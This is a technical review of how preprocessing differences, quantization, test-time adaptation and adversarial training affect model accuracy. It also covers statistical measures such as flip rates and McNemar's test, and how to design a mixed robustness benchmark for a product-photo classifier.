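Studies disagree about whether adversarial training helps against pipeline noise. Wang and colleagues found that it makes ResNet-50 more stable when the resize routine changes. *SysNoise* found that it increased the accuracy drop for 80% of the types of pipeline noise, with serious harm for decoding and resizing. Tang and colleagues found that it harmed convolutional networks and slightly helped transformers.

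The papers use different measures, which may explain this. Wang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues report the spread, while *SysNoise* reports accuracy drops from a reference pipeline. The spread treats all routines alike, so a network could have a small spread and still lose accuracy whenever a routine differs from the reference.

Wang and colleagues publish accuracies for each routine, so this can be checked. The table compares an undefended ResNet-50 with two adversarially trained ones. It shows the spread in accuracy across six resize routines and the drops in accuracy from two different references, in percentage points.

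| Training | Spread | Pillow bilinear to the other five routines | DALI to all six routines | DALI to the other three decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.27 | 2.85 | 1.79 | −0.59 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 1.85 | 1.74 |

With Pillow's bilinear routine as the reference, the accuracy drop shrinks even more than the spread does, so the type of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain it either, because the network trained at 8/255 is about 30% less accurate than the ordinary one in relative terms (53.1% against 75.6%), but its accuracy drop is 95% smaller.

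However, the choice of reference makes a large difference. If DALI is the reference, as it is for the classifiers in *SysNoise*, the strongly trained network loses as much from resizing as the ordinary one and much more from a change of decoder. Each of the more strongly defended networks scores one to two points higher with DALI than with Pillow, while the ordinary one scores lower. Neither paper explains this difference, but it could produce the harm that *SysNoise* reports for decoding and resizing. The comparison is imperfect because *SysNoise* trained its networks with DALI, whereas the undefended version of these networks does best with Pillow. The difference also can't account for all of the harm, since decoding and resizing were only two of the affected types.

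The ordinary network in the table is also unusually sensitive. Its spread is 2.27 points, against 0.55 for the pretrained ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. It loses about five points with nearest-neighbour resizing, much like the ResNet-50 they trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method. Adversarial training therefore removed a weakness that probably came from the training routine, and the adversarially trained network is only slightly more stable than a pretrained network with no defence.

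Tang and colleagues' ordinary convolutional networks may also have been stable already, leaving adversarial training little to improve. That would explain why they saw no benefit, but not why the spread increased. The training pipeline and the choice of reference are therefore the most likely reasons for the disagreement, but the published results don't prove this. Someone would have to train networks with and without adversarial training on the same resize routine, and use that routine as the reference for both.

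The effect of adversarial training can even depend on which program converts the network to 8-bit integers. In *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, Hu, Guo and colleagues trained a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 and converted it with TensorFlow Lite and with Core ML, Apple's equivalent. They measured how much conversion changed accuracy, in either direction, and averaged the size of the change over clean and corrupted test sets. Adversarial training increased this average from 0.20 to 1.02 points with TensorFlow Lite but reduced it from 0.89 to 0.20 with Core ML.

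### Adapting the network during use

Some methods adjust a network while it is in use, without labels. One of them, TENT, makes small changes to the weights to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions, making them more confident. It was designed for corrupted images and set a record on ImageNet-C when it appeared.

*SysNoise* applies test-time adaptation to pipeline noise, and most results get much worse. With TENT, ResNet-50's average accuracy drop rises from 0.98 to 4.81 points for decoders, from 0.75 to 4.67 for resizing and from 0.09 to 3.78 for the colour round trip. Only the two plain vision transformers improve, and only on the colour round trip. The paper suggests that the changes in the images are too small for adaptation to be useful.

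The calculation leaves room for another explanation. The table lists a reference accuracy of 76.39% for ResNet-50 both with and without TENT, so it apparently compares an unadapted network on reference pictures with an adapted one on changed pictures. The reported drop then has two parts:

drop = (reference without TENT − reference with TENT) + (reference with TENT − changed with TENT)

The first part is harm that TENT does to ordinary pictures, regardless of pipeline noise. The colour results give a rough idea of its size, because the colour round trip barely affects a ResNet-50 without TENT. If TENT causes a drop of about 3.7 points on almost any picture, that leaves drops of about 1.1 points for decoders and 1.0 for resizing, close to those without TENT.

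A general loss of accuracy doesn't explain the results for every network. For the standard MobileNetV2, TENT increased the decoder drop from 1.39 to 5.58 points but the colour drop only to 0.77. A general loss should have shown up in both drops, so TENT seems to have made this network more sensitive to the decoder. Reporting the accuracy with TENT on reference pictures would separate the two effects for all the networks.

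TENT also helped in one extreme case, reducing MCUNet's drop with the worst resize routine from 9.31 to 6.22 points, although the average drop over the routines rose from 4.02 to 4.76. Adaptation may be worthwhile when the mismatch is large, as it is with many corruptions.

### Training on several decoders and resize routines

Mix training, the random mixture of decoders or resize routines mentioned earlier, is a defence against pipeline noise. Wang and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, and *SysNoise* reprints the results. It is fairer to compare mix training with training on the best single routines as well as on Pillow's bilinear routine, which is the usual default in PyTorch but a poor choice for a network that may be used with other routines. The table shows accuracy in percent.

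| Routine used in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Worst of six routines | Mean of six | Spread, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 72.09 | 74.46 | 2.02 |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 74.87 | 74.87 | 75.74 | 0.46 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 75.25 | 75.99 | 0.63 |
| Random mixture | 76.15 | 75.79 | 76.16 | 0.27 |

Mix training raises average accuracy by 1.70 points over the default, but by only 0.17 points over OpenCV's bilinear routine alone (0.54 points in the worst case). Choosing a better single routine therefore gives most of the benefit. Networks trained without anti-aliasing, as with OpenCV's bilinear routine, apparently do well on smoother pictures, while networks trained only on smooth pictures do badly on jagged ones.

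One of the other rows may contain a mistake. The network supposedly trained with OpenCV's cubic routine scores 74.82% on that routine and 76.51% on Pillow's cubic routine. All six of its results are within 0.16 points of those for the network trained with Pillow's. It was probably trained with Pillow's routine by accident, in which case nobody has tested training with OpenCV's cubic routine.

For decoders, mix training averaged 76.49%, compared with 76.13% for the best single decoder. Nearly all of the gain was on pictures decoded with FFmpeg, and the FFmpeg results conflict with the main experiment.

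Mix training stabilizes results with a far smaller loss of accuracy than adversarial training. With Pillow's bilinear routine, it lowered accuracy by less than half a point, whereas adversarial training at 8/255 lowered it by 22.5 points and left a larger spread. But Wang and colleagues tested the mixture only on routines it contained, so their experiment doesn't show whether the network would also handle an unfamiliar routine, a corruption or an attack any better.

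### Networks retrained for low precision

Lower precision is a source of pipeline noise, but it could also change how a network responds to natural corruptions and adversarial perturbations. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, tested this with four convolutional architectures, three quantization methods and precisions of 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. Twelve of the 48 combinations failed to train properly. All three methods continue training the network while it uses rounded numbers, so the weights change through training as well as rounding. The table shows results for ResNet-18 with LSQ, one of the three methods. All figures except the spread are accuracies in percent.

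| Precision | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | All small attacks | ImageNet-C | Spread, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit original | 71.06 | 13.96 | 1.30 | 32.78 | 0.53 |
| 8-bit | 71.31 | 16.21 | 1.36 | 31.70 | 1.82 |
| 6-bit | 71.10 | 17.54 | 1.49 | 31.67 | 1.87 |
| 4-bit | 70.52 | 21.27 | 1.78 | 30.95 | 1.90 |
| 2-bit | 65.97 | 33.01 | 3.73 | 26.42 | 2.05 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantization makes networks more robust to attacks and less robust to corruptions and pipeline noise. It does help against attacks, but only those that change each pixel value by at most half a brightness level, changes small enough for rounding to whole levels to remove. Against stronger attacks, accuracy fell almost to zero at every precision. The 2-bit network is 19 points better than the original under PGD, but only 2.4 points better when it must withstand all of several attacks. Gradient masking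 may make PGD a weaker attack on the quantized networks.

The loss on corruptions is small at moderate precision. The 8-bit network is about one point worse than the original on ImageNet-C. The 2-bit network is 6.4 points worse, but it also loses 5.1 points of clean accuracy.

The result for pipeline noise probably has little to do with precision. The spread more than triples between the original and the 8-bit network, then hardly changes between 8 and 4 bits, even though rounding is sixteen times as coarse at 4 bits. With DoReFa, another of the methods, the spread is larger at 8 bits (1.95) than at 4 bits (1.83).

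Retraining with a different resize routine would explain this pattern. The original ResNet-18 does best with OpenCV's bilinear routine (70.82%) and loses only 1.6 points with nearest-neighbour resizing. The 8-bit network does best with Pillow's bilinear and cubic routines (both 70.73%) and loses 4.7 points with nearest-neighbour resizing, as one would expect if it had learned from Pillow's smoother images. Testing a 32-bit network with the same extra training would show how much of the change comes from the number format.

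Corruptions and number formats can also make each other's effects worse. Hu and colleagues converted a small digit classifier to 8-bit integers with TensorFlow Lite and compared its labels with the original network's. The two versions disagreed on 14 of 10,000 clean digits and on 542 digits with simulated fog. Across their experiments, altered or unfamiliar test data led to more disagreements in 82% of comparisons. Some of the counts are odd. One CIFAR-10 network had 514 disagreements on clean pictures but only 70 after a change in brightness.

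Corruption may leave more pictures near a decision boundary, which would explain the general pattern. In 27 of 30 cases, the gap between the two highest probabilities distinguished flips from stable answers at least as well as the other three simple measures. But training the original network further on the pictures that had flipped didn't reduce the total number of flips, because new ones appeared on other pictures.

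## Scoring small changes: accuracy drops, flips and uncertainty

Corruptions and attacks can lower a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points, which is obvious without statistics. Changing the resize routine lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.75 points on average. A drop that small may be partly due to chance, and it may also be the net result of many changes in opposite directions. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) give an extreme case in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They put 31,275 questions to a model with 27 billion weights and to a 4-bit version of it. The 4-bit version got six fewer questions right, a drop of 0.02 points. But 436 answers had changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

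### Four measures of one change

Suppose a network labels 38,000 of 50,000 validation pictures correctly with the reference pipeline, an accuracy of 76%. With a different resize routine, 900 of those pictures go wrong and 700 others come right:

| | Right with new routine | Wrong with new routine |
|---|---|---|
| Right with reference | 37,100 | 900 |
| Wrong with reference | 700 | 11,300 |

Suppose also that 400 of the 11,300 pictures get a different wrong label. Let b be the number of right-to-wrong flips, c the number of wrong-to-right flips, w the number of changes between wrong answers and N the number of pictures. For K configurations with accuracies aₖ and mean accuracy ā, the usual measures are:

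| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (b − c)/N | 0.4 points |
| Correctness flip rate | (b + c)/N | 3.2% |
| Answer disagreement | (b + c + w)/N | 4.0% |
| Standard deviation across configurations | √(Σ(aₖ − ā)²/(K − 1)) | 0.28 points |

The accuracy drop does not show how many answers changed. The flip rate does, but it does not show whether they changed for better or worse, so it would still be 3.2% if all 1,600 flips had been for the worse. The standard deviation shows neither the number of changes nor their direction, and it is zero for two configurations with equal accuracy, however often they disagree.

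Answer disagreement includes changes that may not matter, such as those from one wrong answer to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed correctness flips as a measure for compressed language models and left these changes out, because two models rarely write exactly the same wrong text and users may not care which wrong option a model picks. Including them would have raised the paper's counts on multiple-choice tests by 20% to 40%.

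All four measures miss changes in a model's scores that leave its answer the same. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), changing the batch size altered no labels in 799,620 comparisons of text classifiers' outputs, but it did alter a few decisions that depended on a probability threshold and moved a few items into or out of the top 1% of a ranking.

### Why opposite flips nearly cancel

Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Such a small change in accuracy is surprising at first, because a right answer to a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, whereas a wrong answer can change to only one right one.

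They attribute this to models being less confident when they are wrong. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the largest Llama 2 chat model gave its chosen option a probability that was higher than the next option's by an average of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit conversion of the model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

These rates alone don't make gains and losses balance. If a model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, about 32 right answers and 46 wrong ones would change. If only a third of the 46 became right, there would be about 15 gains and 32 losses. Dutta and colleagues note that the share is usually higher than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's 4-bit example, 430 of the 564 changed wrong answers (76%) became right, though some of the questions had only two options.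 A near-tie is often between the right answer and one wrong one, and a small disturbance can then push the model either way.

### Standard errors and McNemar's test

The 0.4-point drop in the picture example is exact for those 50,000 pictures. The standard error shows how much it would typically vary with a new sample of pictures. Because both runs used the same pictures, the correct formula is

SE = √[((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²)/N]

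which gives 0.08 points. A tester who wrongly treated the runs as independent would add the variances of the two accuracies:

SE = √[a₁(1 − a₁)/N + a₂(1 − a₂)/N]

This gives 0.27 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.24 to 0.56 points with the paired formula and from −0.13 to 0.93 with the unpaired formula, which would leave even the direction of the change uncertain. Pairing helps because most pictures are easy or hard under both routines, and those pictures don't contribute to the difference in accuracy.

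McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the flips. If the two configurations are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

and it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time by chance. In the example it is 200²/1,600 = 25. Put another way, 1,600 fair tosses should give about 800 heads with a standard deviation of 20, and 900 is five standard deviations away. With few flips, a tester can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

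*SysNoise* reports accuracy drops but not flip counts, so a reader can only calculate how many flips each drop could involve and still be statistically significant. Switching ResNet-50 to 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 0.06 points, a net loss of about 30 correct predictions on 50,000 images. That drop is significant under McNemar's test only if fewer than about 235 images (0.47%) flipped. The 0.98-point decoder drop, a net loss of about 490, would be significant even if all 50,000 had flipped.

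Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied an exact version of the test to compressed language models. Storing Llama 3.1 8B's key-value cache and computing its attention in 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The probability of chance producing a drop that large is about 0.00002. They also conclude that the test can confidently detect drops of 0.3 points, based on a 70-billion-weight model with a 0.29-point drop and a probability of 0.025. But the paper reports 17 comparisons, so chance could easily produce one or more results of that strength.

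Since only flips count, testers can save time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times with mild random sampling on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, a little over half of the total. These contained 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused, so the flip rate on them is higher than on the full test.

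### An upgrade that flipped 124 safety prompts

Vitale used DriftBench, the benchmark of serving configurations described earlier, to check a planned upgrade of a server running Llama 3.1 8B. Moving from an H100 GPU with FP16 to a B200 with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, raised throughput by 31%, and the usual quality measure stayed stable. But the answers to 124 of 520 safety prompts flipped, 65 from safe to unsafe and 59 the other way, for a net increase of six unsafe answers, or 1.15 percentage points.

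McNemar's statistic is 6²/124 = 0.29, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 59% of the time. The result provides no evidence that the upgrade changed the overall rate of unsafe answers. It also does not show that the rate stayed the same, because the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 5.3.

Vitale blocked the upgrade because of the flips. That makes sense if the operator had reviewed the old answers and relied on them, since 65 prompts that had got safe answers now got unsafe ones. An operator choosing between the two systems for the first time would have no reason, on this evidence, to prefer the old one.

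The right measure depends on the use. Someone comparing models on a leaderboard needs the accuracy drop and its paired standard error. A company replacing the model in an existing product should also count right-to-wrong flips, because customers will notice when something that used to work stops working. If a phone and a server have to give the same answer, the relevant measure is answer disagreement.

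Judging errors can inflate the flip rate in safety tests, where a person or a program has to judge each text and may judge two equally harmless versions differently. Image benchmarks avoid this problem because they have a fixed answer key, and a mistake in the key can't make an unchanged answer flip. If a safety judge is wrong about 5% of texts, independently each time, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of prompts with no real change will appear to flip. An observed rate of 23.85% would then correspond to a true rate of about 18%. An error rate of 14% could produce all of the observed flips. Comparing the labels with the 516 human safety annotations that Vitale collected would help estimate the judge's error rate.

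### Stable scores in diffusion language models

In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel over several steps. They tested two 8-billion-weight models, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, on three sets of multiple-choice questions and two sets of programming problems. For each setting they varied, they compared every pair of configurations question by question and averaged the disagreement. The table shows some results for LLaDA.

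| Test and setting changed | Standard deviation of accuracy, points | Correctness flips, % | Answer disagreement, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, GPU type | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| PIQA, number format | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| PIQA, batch size | 1.52 | 12.42 | 12.42 |
| ARC-Challenge, number format | 0.23 | 1.31 | 2.33 |
| HumanEval, number format | 0.61 | 6.10 | 48.17 |

On WinoGrande, the two GPU types had the same accuracy, so as many answers must have flipped from right to wrong as from wrong to right. WinoGrande and PIQA have two options per question, so every changed answer is also a correctness flip. On HumanEval, a programming test, answer disagreement counts any difference in the program's text, even if both programs work.

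LLaDA estimates its answers from random samples, and a new batch size may change which random numbers each question receives, so rounding is probably not the main cause of the batch-size result. Results for LLaDA-1.5 support this. Changing the batch size altered 12.29% of its PIQA answers on average, and changing only the random seed in a separate experiment altered 12.12%. With every setting fixed, including the seed, ten launches gave identical answers.

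Fang and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance before the test and comparing it with the 95% interval for the flip rate. With a tolerance of 5%, LLaDA on PIQA is stable under a change of number format (0.58% to 1.31%) and unstable under a change of batch size (11.45% to 13.49%). The result for HumanEval under a change of GPU is inconclusive because the interval (0.61% to 6.10%) contains the tolerance.

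### Separating repeat runs from configurations

Some answers flip even when the setup stays the same. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command for Llama 3.1 8B a second time, 1.31% of its answers flipped. Changing the engine, the type of GPU or the number of GPUs flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of answers, without a significant drop in accuracy.

Kübler and colleagues therefore object to Dutta and colleagues' use of the flip rate as a sign of damage. One 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.71% of answers with no loss of accuracy, almost as many as the version that lost 0.79 points, which flipped 9.03%. But Dutta and colleagues want to know whether a compressed model can stand in for the original, which is a different aim. They also found that compressed models with many flips did worse in open conversation, which accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't reveal. Kübler and colleagues are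 right that the flip rate isn't necessarily zero when there is no damage, but repeat runs can supply a baseline.

Suppose configuration A answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and configuration B with probability qᵢ. The chance of a correctness flip is pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − pᵢ) between A and B, 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) between two independent runs of A, and 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) between two runs of B. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the rate between A and B leaves

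excess = average over i of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The excess averages zero only if every question has the same chance of a correct answer under both configurations. The same subtraction works for changed answers.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the repeat rates and the configuration effects on the same 2,400 questions. They tested two models that choose from a fixed list of options, and counted changed answers:

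| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Transformers to vLLM, 16-bit | 8 | 13 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit in vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

For the 9B model in 4 bits, the excess is 139 − (0 + 20)/2 = 129 answers, or 5.4% of the questions. Restarts therefore explain little of the 4-bit effect, but the changes they cause are as large as some of the differences between engines.

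One repeat may not be enough to measure how much answers vary between restarts. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B model's 4-bit server a third time, its answers differed from the second run's on 4 questions and from the first run's on 22. A tester with only the last two runs would have underestimated the variation more than fivefold. The number of answers that differed from the 16-bit model's in Transformers was much steadier, at 137, 139 and 137 for the three runs, so restarting mostly changed which near-ties flipped rather than how many.

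Running both formats on one engine also matters. The 9B model's 8-bit version disagreed with the 16-bit version on 51 questions when both ran in vLLM, but on 47 when the 16-bit version ran in Transformers instead. Some of the changes from the engine and the number format evidently cancelled, so a tester can't subtract one effect from the other.

Pape and colleagues advise researchers to report variation within an engine separately from differences between engines. They ran every configuration with twelve random seeds. With greedy decoding, most engines scored the same each time, but vLLM's score for Qwen3 30B on GPQA Diamond had a standard deviation of 1.44 points. Even when scores repeat exactly, they remain uncertain because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. A net change of ten correct answers is statistically significant under McNemar's test only if no more than 26 answers in total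 flipped between right and wrong.

### The worst of eleven resize methods

*SysNoise* reports the largest drop over up to eleven resize methods, six from Pillow and five from OpenCV. Such a maximum tends to overestimate the drop on new pictures, because each measured drop includes sampling error and picking the largest favours methods whose error happened to be upward.

Suppose all eleven methods have a true drop of 0.40 points and independent errors with a standard error of 0.08. The largest of eleven normally distributed errors averages 1.59 standard errors above zero, so the reported maximum would average 0.53 points. With only 1,000 pictures and the same flip rate, the standard error would be 0.57 and the maximum would average about 1.3 points. The real bias is smaller because the methods share the same pictures and reference run, which makes their errors similar.

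With 50,000 images, this bias is much too small to explain why ResNet-50's largest resize drop is nearly a point above its mean. It matters more when the methods are nearly equal or the test set is small. The number of methods matters too, since adding methods can raise the maximum but never lower it. Averages such as the mean corruption error don't have this selection bias.

A tester can avoid the bias by finding the worst method on one half of the pictures and measuring its drop on the other half. Simulation can also show whether the largest drop exceeds what chance would produce. Kübler and colleagues do this for the worst of several question sets. They keep the number of flips in each set fixed, choose each flip's direction by a simulated coin toss, and record the largest standardised drop. They repeat this many times to see how large that drop gets when accuracy has not truly fallen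 on any set. Their method assumes that the sets contain different questions. Resize methods are all tested on the same pictures, so the tester would have to resample whole pictures and keep all eleven results for each picture together.

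## Designing and reading a mixed benchmark

As a typical case, suppose an online marketplace wants to test a classifier that flags photographs of prohibited goods. A server checks every listing, and the phone app runs the same network in 8-bit integers to give sellers an early warning. Phones differ, many sellers take poor photographs, and a few try to get past the check, so the company needs a mixed benchmark that covers all three kinds of change.

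### The design in steps

1. Fix the reference pipeline, here the server's, down to library versions. The name of a resize method isn't enough. For his comparison of resize libraries, Shocher lists each library's version and interpolation settings and, for one library, how it treats the picture's edges. Without a sound reference, a pipeline fault can pass for a natural change. Direct resizing nearly tripled the error on Gao and colleagues' handheld ultrasound pictures, and a tester could easily have blamed the probe.

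2. Record the training pipeline. In the experiment that *SysNoise* reprints, switching from Pillow's bilinear to its nearest-neighbour routine lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for a ResNet-50 trained on bilinear pictures. The same switch raised accuracy by 1.1 points for one trained on nearest-neighbour pictures.

3. List the configurations that occur in deployment, with the share of users who have each. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) argues that compression, camera tuning and buffering belong on such a list, because they all shape the numbers that reach the network.

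4. Choose corruptions from the expected setting. Product photographs rarely contain snow, but many are dark or blurred. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for counting people in crowds, followed a picture from the weather through the lens and sensor to video compression. They kept the strength of rain and snow within the range of real photographs. They also corrected the answer key for seven of their 23 corruptions, such as cropping, that can remove people from the picture.

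5. State the threat model, including whether the attacker knows the preprocessing. A seller can upload any file, so the limit should apply to the file rather than to the array inside the server.

6. Run each change alone, then test selected combinations.

### Resize first or blur first?

The order of corruption and resizing can decide whether a test finds any effect at all. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, showed vision-language models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They added blur or noise and recorded how often each model went with the picture. Their model of the choice is

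log-odds that the picture wins = a log τ − bπ + c

where τ is the picture's clarity, which falls as blur or noise increases, and π is the strength of the model's expectation when it sees no picture. The weight a shows how much clarity matters.

Three of the models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels a side. When blur and noise were applied at full size, their weights were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01. When the same levels were applied after resizing, they were 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. If the logarithm is natural and the picture wins 75% of the time at first, a tenfold loss of clarity lowers that to about 60% at a weight of 0.31, but only to 72% at 0.06.

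Shrinking an image removes much of the noise and blur added to it. Suppose a program reduces a picture from 1,344 to 336 pixels a side by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels falls to 20/√16 = 5, and a blur 4 pixels wide becomes 1 pixel wide. Plain bilinear resizing averages only four of the sixteen pixels in each block, which leaves noise of 10. Changing the resize routine therefore also changes the strength of any noise added before resizing.

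Vankadaru and DuTell recommend stating the level of damage in pixels at the model's input size. This is fairer for comparing networks' robustness, but it can exaggerate the harm from real camera noise, which enters before the app shrinks the picture. The marketplace should add low-light noise at full size, run the whole pipeline, and report how much noise remains at the network's input.

Source pictures of different sizes raise a similar problem. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests person detection in aerial search-and-rescue pictures, sets blur lengths per 1,000 pixels of the longer side, so that a blur covers the same share of every frame. Hasan and Peng instead scale motion blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads.

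### What saving the test pictures adds

The light JPEG compression in ImageNet-C's files can change both models' scores and the gap between them. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary network and a noise-trained one on corruptions applied in memory and on the published files. Averaged over three types of noise, defocus blur and glass blur, the noise-trained network led by 20.1 points on the in-memory corruptions but only 4.7 on the files. The overall averages for the two tests aren't directly comparable because the in-memory test lacks motion blur, snow and frost.

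Compression may not be the only cause. The ordinary network lost 9.2 points on defocus blur and only 3.7 on Gaussian noise, although a blurred picture has little fine detail for compression to remove. A difference in picture size between the two versions could also have contributed.

Taori and colleagues handle the problem by listing in-memory and stored corruptions as separate conditions. Saving the pictures in a lossless format would avoid the problem. *AegisBench* publishes instructions for generating its pictures instead of the picture files. It derives every random choice from the picture's identifier, the corruption, the severity and one global seed, so anyone can regenerate the same test set.

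Saving an attacked picture also changes it by rounding its pixel values. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding has almost no effect on large perturbations, but minimal ones can stop working. To account for this, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports success rates only after rounding. When rounding spoils an attack, the paper's method changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, and this search never failed. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rounds each value in the direction that raises the loss, so 120.4 can become 121 instead of 120. Neither repair is possible under a threat model that limits changes to 0.5/255, because the only whole-number change an attacker can make is zero.

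Further processing can weaken saved attacks much more. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that find the right place to click on a screen. Its untargeted attack succeeded on 75.07% of pictures for one model and 72.93% for another. After JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur, the rates fell below 21% and 17%. The attack had not taken this processing into account, so the drop measures only how fragile the saved attacks are. To measure security under a new configuration, the tester has to recompute the attack through that configuration.

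### When the effects don't add up

Two changes interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

When *SysNoise* added changes to a ResNet-50 one after another, the accuracy loss from 8-bit integers rose from 0.06 to 1.09 points, while the loss from resizing fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.71. The paper takes this fall as evidence that preprocessing changes overlap, but 0.75 is the mean over the resize routines. The paper describes the experiment as a worst-case study, which suggests that it used the worst routine. If so, 0.71 should be compared with that routine's 1.69, and the overlap is much larger.

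As another check, the table uses the published totals to compare the sum of the drops from each change alone, taking the worst decoder and resize routine, with the drop from all changes together.

| Model | Sum of single drops | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.06 | 3.95 |
| RegNetX-400M | 4.44 | 5.70 |
| Swin-Tiny | 3.92 | 4.93 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 10.55 | 10.67 |
| DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 | 7.15 | 4.51 |

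The near-match for ResNet-50 results from interactions that roughly cancel. For DeepLabV3, the wrong pooling convention alone lowers the score by 4.02 points and the wrong interpolation inside the network lowers it by 3.06, yet all the changes together lower it by only 4.51. The effects of these two errors evidently overlap considerably.

With the stepwise method, the measured effect of a change also depends on when the tester adds it. Suppose A alone lowers the score by 1 point, B alone has no effect, and both together lower it by 3 points. B then appears to lower the score by 2 points if added last, while A appears to lower it by 3 if added last. The 1.09-point drop is therefore the effect of 8-bit integers after a particular set of changes, not of 8-bit integers alone.

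A factorial design avoids this by running every combination of settings. Five settings with two options each need 32 runs, compared with 6 for testing a baseline and then one change at a time. Testing the baseline, each change alone and each pair of changes takes 16 runs, which is enough to calculate all the pairwise interactions. Lin and colleagues used a small factorial design when they combined two pictures with two tile layouts.

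Hasan and Peng crossed corruptions with number formats on a much larger scale. They tested 26 models on four datasets in 32-bit, FP16 and INT8, using clean pictures and 23 corruptions at three severities, for a total of 21,840 combinations. FP16 hardly changed the effect of corruption. INT8 changed it more, making some models more sensitive and others less, and the ranking of models on corrupted pictures depended on the format.

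Their measure of this interaction can mislead. It takes the percentage by which corruption raises a model's counting error and subtracts the corresponding percentage for the 32-bit version. Suppose a 32-bit model miscounts by 60 people on clean pictures and 90 on corrupted ones, an increase of 50%. If its INT8 version miscounts by 66 and 93, the increase is only 41%. The INT8 version then looks 9 points more robust, even though its error is higher on both sets. Hasan and Peng therefore also report the clean and corrupted errors.

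Numerical precision can also affect how vulnerable a network is to attacks. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that a quantized network can be much easier to fool even when it loses no accuracy on clean images. Rounding removes small disturbances at the input, but the network amplifies what remains from layer to layer. Xiao and colleagues found that quantization helped against very weak attacks, so the effect depends on the attack's strength. A clean-accuracy test would not reveal either the harm or the benefit.

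The number of runs grows quickly when a benchmark tests every combination of factors. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), a study of quantized vision-language models, combined ten models with three precisions, two choices of which part to quantize, three random seeds, three data scenarios and 16 method variants. This produced 8,640 versions, which took more than 700,000 runs to test.

The marketplace can test far fewer combinations. Each phone's settings come together, so it should test the whole configuration of each common phone rather than every possible mix of settings. A factorial test is worth running when a configuration does worse than the effects of its individual changes suggest, or when a corruption is common on the phones with the weakest pipeline.

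### How strong should each change be?

Comparing the three kinds of change seems to require equal severity, but there are several ways to define it.

Matching changes by norm gives them all the same total size in pixel values. This suits a narrow scientific question, such as whether resize differences do more harm than random noise of the same size. It doesn't work as a general scale because shifting an image by one pixel produces a large norm, while changing the number format produces none.

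Matching by visibility is a reasonable way to reflect users' expectations, since people are unlikely to accept a changed answer when they can't see a change in the picture. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) defines severity by how much people perceive a picture to have changed, and warns that covering only part of the range can bias the results. Similarity formulas are easier to use than human judgments but are an imperfect substitute. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used them to set levels for simulated sensor faults, such as dead pixels, before testing any model. At the highest level, the faults were still often harsher than natural corruptions assigned the same level. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that the same level of degradation may affect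 models differently.

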